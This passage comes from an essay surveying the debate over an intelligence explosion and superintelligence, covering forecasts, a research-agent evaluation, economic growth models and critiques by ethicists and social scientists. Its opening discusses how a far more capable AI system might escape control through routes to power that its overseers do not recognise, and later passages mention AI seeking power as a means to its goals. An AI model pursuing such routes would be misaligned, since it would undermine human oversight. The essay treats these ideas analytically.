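This part is less convincing, because somebody had to be intelligent enough to invent the tools. MIRI's reply to Chollet also gives an example that suggests why a far more capable system might be hard to control. A person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. Similarly, people guarding against such a system can block the routes to power that they recognise, but they may miss others.

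*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that diffusion is slow, that progress has speed limits and that control is adequate without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from that continuity to normality. Effects that are gradual at first would be consistent with either view.

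Slow diffusion would also do little to delay the start of an intelligence explosion, because a frontier lab invents the methods, builds the product and is its own first customer. Anthropic didn't have to wait decades for other institutions to adapt before using Claude, which the company says had written 80% of the code it merged by May. Narayanan and Kapoor must therefore identify another obstacle to self-improvement, and they propose the need for real-world feedback. They think AI that can do practically everything will require such feedback, and that clever laboratory work can't replace it.

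### What both sides accept

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. Two months later, they and three of that scenario's authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

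The five define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that things will not be normal at all if it arrives within the next decade. The three from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, though they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run.

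The sceptics and the people they were arguing with both thought AI might match expert humans on every major existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be much surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast already looks too cautious after AI's work in mathematics this year.

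The statement makes clear that "normal technology" is a conditional forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeated the condition in a keynote to machine learning researchers in July. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still denies that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study both the prospects for self-improvement and the bottlenecks. The three researchers are among several academics who now take the possibility of self-improvement seriously.

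Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had written online that the AI they were building might kill billions of people. He thinks the labs are "many, many key technical innovations away", and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without technical details. But he does fear the pursuit of superintelligence, which he blames for reckless hacking experiments at OpenAI this summer.

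Newport is right that "the models will work it out" doesn't explain how to build anything. But he doesn't name the missing innovations, so nobody can check whether the labs have made them. He also doesn't know that superintelligence is many innovations away if nobody knows what it requires.

### Can AI do the research itself?

Kirgis and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, tried to test the disputed step directly with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because nobody has published it, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is much noisier. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees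 disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, whose authors include two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other, whose authors include a researcher at the University of Toronto, was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables has shifted away from what the model was built for. In each case the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. Twelve collaborators had predicted the results, and their median probability of a "weak accept" or better was 30%.

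On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering well. They fixed faulty equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one software bug, although most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' initial ideas were also sensible and resembled the human authors' early approaches.

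When those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such solution existed. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human graders gave later, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, it saw nearly all the same failures.

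We can't learn much from a sample of two about how often agents would succeed. If they had a 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper, as the collaborators predicted, they would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). With a 50% chance, they would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The way they failed is better evidence, because neither paper came close to being acceptable and the same mistakes appeared with two companies' models.

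The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The team also acknowledges that some of its core members are known for thinking runaway superintelligence unlikely. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so a result published in August may already understate what AI can do.

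Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress at a frontier lab depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If progress depends mostly on scores, self-improvement could accelerate without any AI ever writing a good conference paper. If open-ended research is essential, people will remain a bottleneck until AI learns better judgment. The AI reviewers might help teach it that judgment, since developers can train a model against any reliable judge. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell yet whether those reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything.

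## What do economists say about explosive growth?

Few economists who have studied explosive growth call it impossible. Most accept that growth could explode if machines could do all the work that people do. They disagree about whether machines will ever be able to do this, and about how much AI will add to growth in the meantime. Some published estimates have AI adding a tenth of a percentage point or less to annual growth, while others have the economy growing by more than 30% a year.

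An economic singularity would be a point after which growth keeps accelerating to rates that no large economy has sustained. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017) puts the threshold at 20% a year, which would double an economy in under four years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines "explosive growth" as world economic growth above 30% a year. By comparison, the American economy has recently grown by about 2.4% a year.

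An intelligence explosion could happen without an economic one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities that make it useful in the rest of the economy. If only the narrow abilities improved rapidly, AI software could advance at an accelerating pace while GDP growth hardly changed. Conversely, economic growth explodes in Nordhaus's model even though computers improve at a steady rate and never redesign themselves.

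### Six tests for a singularity

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). He argues that cheap computing can't make growth explode by itself because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Whether growth explodes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change.

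If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. Computing, the fastest-improving input, then makes up a growing share of production. Since the economy uses part of its output to build more computers, growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and economic growth slows to the rate at which labour grows.

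In one simulation, Nordhaus kept labour constant, set the elasticity at 1.25 and let information capital improve by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of income had fallen almost to zero.

Nordhaus tested for six signs of explosive growth in American data that mostly ended around 2014. The final version of his paper, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the six tests every month.

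| What the test looks for | Nordhaus's result | Stanford update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, since the elasticity is close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
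| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on one |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. That share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. He also found that the share of American consumer spending going to the goods whose prices fell fastest had shrunk slightly since 1929, which tends to slow growth.

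Nordhaus's reading of the data was reasonable, but his date of 2100 means little because he got it by extending a trend in a straight line, which assumes that nothing will accelerate. The Stanford researchers also doubt one of his negative results. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output before a singularity, and found that it hadn't. The researchers point out that once machines drive growth, each unit of capital might produce more and more, so capital could shrink relative to output.

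In July, two of the Stanford tracker's 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. "Mild" means that an indicator is in the top fifth of the range one would expect if its earlier trend had levelled off in 2010, and "strong" means the top twentieth. Six indicators were therefore in the top fifth, where chance alone would put two or three. But both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends. Output and productivity, which would show an explosion most directly, show no break.

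Official statistics may understate American growth. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026), by researchers at Epoch AI, estimates that they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The researchers think this has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Even two extra points would leave growth far below 20%.

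### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He relies on Hulten's theorem, according to which a modest improvement in some tasks raises the productivity of the whole economy by roughly

share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He fills in the two numbers as follows:

1. Language models could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
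2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task, the average from early experiments with call-centre workers and writers.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14%.

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge. When he allows for harder tasks, his ten-year estimate drops below 0.53%.

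Everything here except labour's share of costs is based on AI from 2023 or earlier. The list of affected tasks reflects what GPT-4 could do, and the 23% comes from research on computer vision.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with newer data. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks lasting 20 to 60 minutes, alone or with one of 13 AI models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute, and each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The paper extrapolates this trend to the middle of the coming decade, which gives a 175% rise in productivity on affected tasks. It also assumes that companies will find AI profitable for every task it can affect, and concludes that AI will raise total productivity by about 20% over ten years.

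That estimate is too high because the paper puts a productivity increase into a formula that should use a cost saving. Someone who becomes 175% more productive does a job in 1/2.75 of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost, not 175%. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about 7%.

| Assumptions | Tasks affected | Total cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 14% | 0.66% |
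| AI becomes profitable for every exposed task | 19.9% | 14% | 2.9% |
| AI saves 64% of labour costs | 4.6% | 36% | 1.7% |
| Both of these changes | 19.9% | 36% | 7.2% |
| AI does every task and labour costs nothing | 100% | 57% | 57% |

(The last three rows use a labour share of 57%, as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* does.)

So plausible updates can raise Acemoglu's result about elevenfold, to 7.2%, but that still adds only 0.7 percentage points a year. The bottom row, where AI does all the work for free, matters more for the singularity. Even then, the formula would give growth of about 4.6% a year, because nobody can save more than 100% of a cost. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it isn't reliable at that extreme. But since the formula can't produce explosive growth whatever numbers go into it, its results aren't evidence against explosive growth.

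The formula leaves out AI that speeds up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for dismissing this in a single sentence, although it could be AI's most important effect on the economy. The criticism is fair, but the omission matters less for a ten-year forecast than for a longer one, because discoveries take time to become products.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use similar methods but find larger effects. They estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That is at least seven times Acemoglu's figure, though Aghion and Bunel expect the boost to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

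Acemoglu takes the possibility of much larger changes seriously. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), in July he joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers in signing a warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. He could sign it without giving up his estimate, because the statement concerns what could happen. His own comment on it was about redirecting AI to benefit workers.

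### One task left over

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made probably the most influential economic argument against a singularity, in a paper they circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. They argue that tasks often complement each other, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Growth is then limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. They conclude, in Tadepalli's summary, that growth can explode only if automation is complete.

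Suppose an economy has four equally important tasks. Machines do three of them and get twice as good every year, while people do the fourth and never improve. Let M be the performance of the machines and H that of the people, both starting at 1. If the elasticity of substitution is ½, the tasks are complements and output is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.75/M + 0.25/H)

If the elasticity is 2, the tasks are fairly good substitutes and output is

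Y = (0.75√M + 0.25√H)²

| Year | Output, complements | Growth that year | Output, substitutes | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.6 | 60% | 1.7 | 72% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 43% | 3.1 | 78% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9% | 20 | 91% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.3% | 588 | 98% |

If machines and people are complements, output never exceeds 4, however good the machines become. The machines are the same in both cases, so the difference in output depends entirely on how well they can substitute for people.

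*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* contains a real example of a human bottleneck. Professionals working without AI earned an average grade of 3.5 out of 7, and the strongest models working alone earned more than 6. Professionals who used AI averaged about 4.35 whether the model was strong or weak, so their involvement made the strongest models' work worse.

The argument is compatible with rapid growth before the bottleneck takes hold. In the example, workers whose jobs the machines take over could move to the fourth task. This would quadruple the number of people doing it and raise the ceiling on output from 4 to 16. If they had all moved by year 10, output would have grown almost sixteenfold, an average of 32% a year. Growth would pass Davidson's threshold for explosive growth for a decade, though the number of people doing the fourth task would still eventually limit output.

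Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give another reason to think that people will always have something to do. They argue that innovation keeps creating new tasks at which people are better than machines. Nordhaus answers that superintelligent machines would automate new tasks faster than anyone could create them, though he calls this highly speculative.

### The case for an explosion

Davidson notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, but that the growth of the world economy has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years. He explains both facts with a feedback loop. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do people's work would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into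 extra machines.

How fast would such an economy grow? If machines do all the work, it grows at about

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of machinery

ignoring wear and tear. An economy that invests a quarter of its output, and whose machines produce 40% of their own value each year, grows by 10% a year. To reach 30%, the machines would have to produce 120% of their value each year, which means paying for their own replacement in ten months. Full automation with mediocre machines would therefore fall short of an explosion. But the rate keeps rising for as long as the machines keep improving, and in this economy the machines also do the research.

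Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in 2024 and gave three reasons to expect explosive growth. An AI workforce would restore the feedback that Davidson describes, it could expand much faster than a human population, and automating a large part of the economy within a few years would itself cause a jump in output. They also examined nine objections and thought most of them unlikely to settle the matter. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

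There are therefore two answers to the bottleneck argument. If AI can do everything, no human task limits the economy, and Aghion, Jones and Jones agree that growth could then explode. If AI can do most things but not all, output may still multiply before the remaining tasks limit it, as it does in the example when workers move.

Objections based on physical limits and regulation are harder to answer, and Erdil and Besiroglu leave both open. Nordhaus, despite his doubts about timing, doesn't think that natural resources rule out a singularity. He calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. But the energy needed to make steel or grow wheat has not fallen by a comparable factor.

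Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop that runs through the economy. Better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Under simple assumptions, AI progress keeps accelerating on its own if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose the loop through better algorithms has a strength of 0.7, and the loops through chips and data have a combined strength of 0.4. Neither would be enough alone, but together they total 1.1, which is above the threshold.

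A version of this is already happening inside AI companies, which spend their growing revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation found the feedback too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but it covered only the algorithmic loop. They left out the economic loops because they expect those to work more slowly. Their negative result is therefore good evidence about AI research in 2026 but much weaker evidence about growth over several decades.

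### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expects the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Yet on average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including a 14% chance of rapid progress.

The survey also asked the economists to assume that the rapid scenario comes true. By 2030, AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers would do years of research in months or even days. The median economist then expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, with a range of 1% to 7%. AI experts who answered the same question said 5.3%. The extra percentage point of growth in the economists' forecast would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast, but growth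 would still be far from explosive.

This is the strongest evidence that economists doubt the economic claim itself, not just the technology. AI's achievements since the survey probably raise the chance of the rapid scenario above 14%, at least for cognitive work, but they don't affect the 3.5% forecast, which already assumes that scenario. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

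The economists mostly cited bottlenecks in their written reasons: slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some of these fit the scenario poorly. If robots can work in any factory and AI can do years of research in days, an ageing workforce shouldn't hold growth back much. Some respondents may not have thought through the scenario's implications, though others could reasonably expect governments to limit what such machines do.

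The sample is small and may not represent the profession. The survey team invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% finished a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference.

Economists who study past growth are the most likely to reject the mechanism outright. Nordhaus reports that they haven't taken unbounded growth seriously, because productivity hasn't accelerated and the models that predict unbounded growth assume that research never runs into diminishing returns. Nordhaus himself accepts that growth could explode but doubts that it will soon. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that it could if machines can do every essential task. Acemoglu leaves the mechanism out of his calculation but doesn't refute it. Most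 of the economists in the survey seem to dispute how large and fast the effect would be, since they expect AI to raise growth but consider rates above 10% very unlikely, even if machines outperform people at most tasks.

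## What do ethicists, historians and social scientists object to?

Ethicists, historians and social scientists mostly object to the practice of forecasting a singularity. They ask who makes the forecasts, whose interests the forecasts serve and what the forecasts displace. Some take no position on whether a singularity is coming. Others dismiss the idea as fantasy, but their arguments for this are usually less convincing than their criticisms of how people use the idea.

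### Dropping the "if"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, set out an early version of the objection in *If and Then* (2007). He was writing mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but some of his examples came from Kurzweil and Bostrom. He complained that writers on ethics start with a technology that might be possible and end with a demand that people act now. One of his examples goes roughly like this:

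1. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was tantamount to murder.
2. So anyone who now doubts that research will find the cure is complicit in murder.

The first statement is reasonable, but the second omits the "if", which removes the need to ask how likely the cure is. Nordmann thinks this matters because "ethical concern is a scarce resource", and people who devote it to implausible futures have less left for the technologies around them.

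People often drop the "if" by extrapolating a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, the devices might be as fast as natural speech by 2020. Two data points hardly support any particular date. Adding 38 bits every four years gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while multiplying by 20 every four years gives 1.4 million bits, far faster than anyone can talk.

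Nordmann also criticized a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating an uncertain outcome as if it were as likely as not. The complaint is understandable given Bostrom's wording, but his conclusion requires only that the chance was too large to ignore. Given what AI can do twenty years later, he was right about that.

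Nordmann wanted people to treat such visions as they had treated global warming, by first making sure that the trend was real. That's a fair demand, and recent attempts to measure returns to AI research are the kind of evidence he was asking for. He also suggested that an extrapolation deserves discussion if it is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding. Superintelligence easily passes this test in 2026, so a philosopher who accepts Nordmann's argument has good reason to examine the idea now, if only to question the vision behind the spending.

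A year later, in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Nordmann made the bolder claim that the story of the singularity is wrong because technological progress isn't accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. He thought the inventions since his own birth in 1956 had made far less difference. His argument is a reasonable reply to Kurzweil, who extrapolated from the whole history of technology. It has little bearing on Good's intelligence explosion, which couldn't have started by 2008 because no machine could yet do AI research.

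Nordmann also suggested that scientists don't object more because experts in large interdisciplinary projects have to take each other's claims on trust, so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". If he is right, agreement among such researchers is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The TESCREAL argument

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an article that blamed the desire to build AGI on a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Extropians and cosmists hope technology will transform life, and singularitarians expect this to happen through superintelligence. Rationalists are a largely online community devoted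 to better reasoning. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, as do many effective altruists.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, makes the central claim that the values behind much of the push for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". In a 2025 summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal explains how Gebru and Torres reach this conclusion. They describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton, and its supporters tried to control who had children. Supporters of the second, in the 1990s, hoped to improve people by genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres say that first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other ideologies in the bundle are closely connected to it. They also find that the ideologies share a preoccupation with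 IQ, a belief that AGI will bring either utopia or apocalypse, and many billionaire backers.

The historical link to eugenics is strongest for transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The link is weaker for the intelligence explosion, which Good proposed in 1965, before most of these movements existed. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk magazine, Ozy Brennan calls the beliefs only loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. It groups people who think AGI could kill everyone and want to slow it down with people who want to build it as fast as possible. Torres answers that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future, according to DAIR. That may be true of the future they hope for, but they disagree about whether humanity would survive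 to reach it.

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about all the history, concluding from it that AI will never surpass people would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin. Galton, for example, founded eugenics and also introduced correlation to statistics, but his eugenics is no reason to reject correlation.

Some objections concern the character of individual forecasters. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) recalls a 1996 email in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that white people are more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologized in 2023, though Grba thinks he failed to withdraw the claim. The email is evidence about Bostrom, but not about whether AI gets harder to improve as it becomes more capable, which is what his forecast depends on.

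A forecast's origins matter when the only reason to believe it is that other people do. If researchers expect superintelligence because they joined a movement that expects it, their agreement shouldn't persuade an outsider. But an outsider can check an equation or an estimate without trusting the person who produced it.

Gebru and Torres mostly avoid the fallacy themselves, since their conclusion is about what engineers should build. As Jaiswal explains, they argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. This is probably their best argument, and it doesn't depend on eugenics. People who fear a superintelligent machine could accept the argument too, because they also think labs are building something whose behaviour nobody can fully test.

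Later writers are not always so careful. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the AI safety movement's idea of humanity leaves out Black and marginalized people. It also describes superintelligence as the "ultimate fantasy" of most TESCREAL proponents. Gebru and Torres's history supports "fantasy" in the sense of something these proponents long for, but not in the sense of something that can't happen.

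### A bad goal for research

AGI could be a poor thing to aim for even if everyone who wanted it had admirable motives. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make this case in a position paper for a leading machine learning conference. The sixteen authors include computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists, two of them at Google. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

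- *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word for different things and think they agree.
- *Supercharging bad science.* Vague goals produce claims that no experiment could refute.
- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Any definition of intelligence involves a choice about which abilities are worth having, but researchers present it as purely technical.
- *Goal lottery.* A goal wins because of money or luck rather than merit.
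- *Generality debt.* Researchers promise a tool for everything and put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", from handling many tasks to coping with unfamiliar data.
- *Normalized exclusion.* The people affected, experts in other fields and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say.

The first trap makes forecasts hard to compare, because two forecasters who both say "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different events. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, its agreement with Microsoft instead defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very profitable advertising system might meet the second definition without coming close to the first, while a highly capable system that OpenAI gave away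 might meet only the first.

But this is a reason to ask forecasters for definitions, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make no forecast of their own. An intelligence explosion also doesn't depend on how the word is defined, since it would require only skill at AI research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, as other researchers have tried to do by proposing levels of AGI similar to the standard levels of driving automation. They admit they can't rule out that such efforts will help, but they argue that a field as varied as AI should pursue many specific goals, and that the term "AGI" has acquired too much cultural baggage for careful definitions to fix.

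Their historical example, the decades when most of the field neglected neural networks, is a good argument for funding a range of approaches. It's less clearly an argument against AGI research, since neural networks were themselves an unpopular bet on a general method.

### Extinction in journals and in politics

Critics who study technology and society also worry about how such forecasts affect governments. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, gives several examples. In a 2023 speech to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, about the "risk of extinction from AI". The center also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable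 for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

These examples show that the idea reached policymakers, but not that it changed much policy. Another of their examples seems mistaken. Bareis and colleagues write that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen has publicly ridiculed fears that AI will kill everyone.

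Their main work is a review of the scholarly literature. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233, removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only in passing, and read the remaining 81. Many defined advanced AI by its consciousness or autonomy without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Some gave exact-looking probabilities for events with no precedent. Almost none discussed chips, investment, politics or the companies that own the infrastructure. Thorstad, who discussed bottlenecks, was one of the few exceptions.

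This is a serious criticism of those 81 papers. Bareis and colleagues also conclude that the futures described are "wishful worries" (problems it would be nice to have) and not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritize. That doesn't follow from the review. A forecast that overlooks chips is badly argued, but it fails only if a chip shortage would prevent what it predicts. Economists have since added chips and data to their models, and the results don't settle the matter.

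Grba's critique is similar but angrier. He traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the industry's interests, and suggests that "superintelligence" can usually be replaced with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" in these stories without changing their meaning. This works well for the vaguer prophecies, but not for a claim such as "AI efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort", which researchers can at least try to measure.

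Grba also offers two arguments about the forecast itself. One is that superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate predictions of it against the past. That should lower everyone's confidence, including that of people who are sure it won't happen. The other is that software built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom argues instead that a machine might seek power as a means to almost any goal, which Grba's objection doesn't address.

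### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Almost all these critics think talk of superintelligence distracts from harms that AI is already causing. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says such talk "redirects attention and resources" and makes AGI look unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that this apparent inevitability gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use.

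The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect public opinion in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have to divide limited time and money, because worry may not be limited in the same way.

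Lawmakers in Europe also seem to have managed both. Von der Leyen gave her speech while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and the law it adopted in 2024 covers hiring, credit scoring and policing as well as the risks of the most capable models. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, an outside auditor with access to a model can look for racial bias and dangerous abilities.

Grba points out that effective altruists began with global health and poverty, and that many later turned to the long-term future. If AI risk has drawn money away from anything, it may be from malaria prevention rather than from research on biased software. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise observes that doubts about an AI catastrophe would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

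Whether such a shift is a mistake depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. One argument for waiting, as reconstructed in *Why They Disagree* (2025), is that if superintelligence is centuries away, people today can do little about it and later generations will be better placed to act. The argument is persuasive on that timeline, but not if superintelligence is ten years away.

The size of the probability matters just as much. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.001% chance means 80,000. Critics are right that nobody knows which figure is closer. But critics who call the subject a waste of attention are assuming that the probability is low, so on this point they have to argue about the forecast.

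Some critics also suspect the motives of people who warn about AI. Grba thinks that leading AI companies stress the dangers so that governments will license only them to build AGI. This is probably partly true, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill, which is surprising if they want regulators to take catastrophe seriously.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell, so a wish to sell AI doesn't explain their warnings. Bareis and colleagues list the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories of public warnings, alongside company leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. They could still be wrong, and scholars on both sides benefit when their subject attracts grants.

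### How to count these critics

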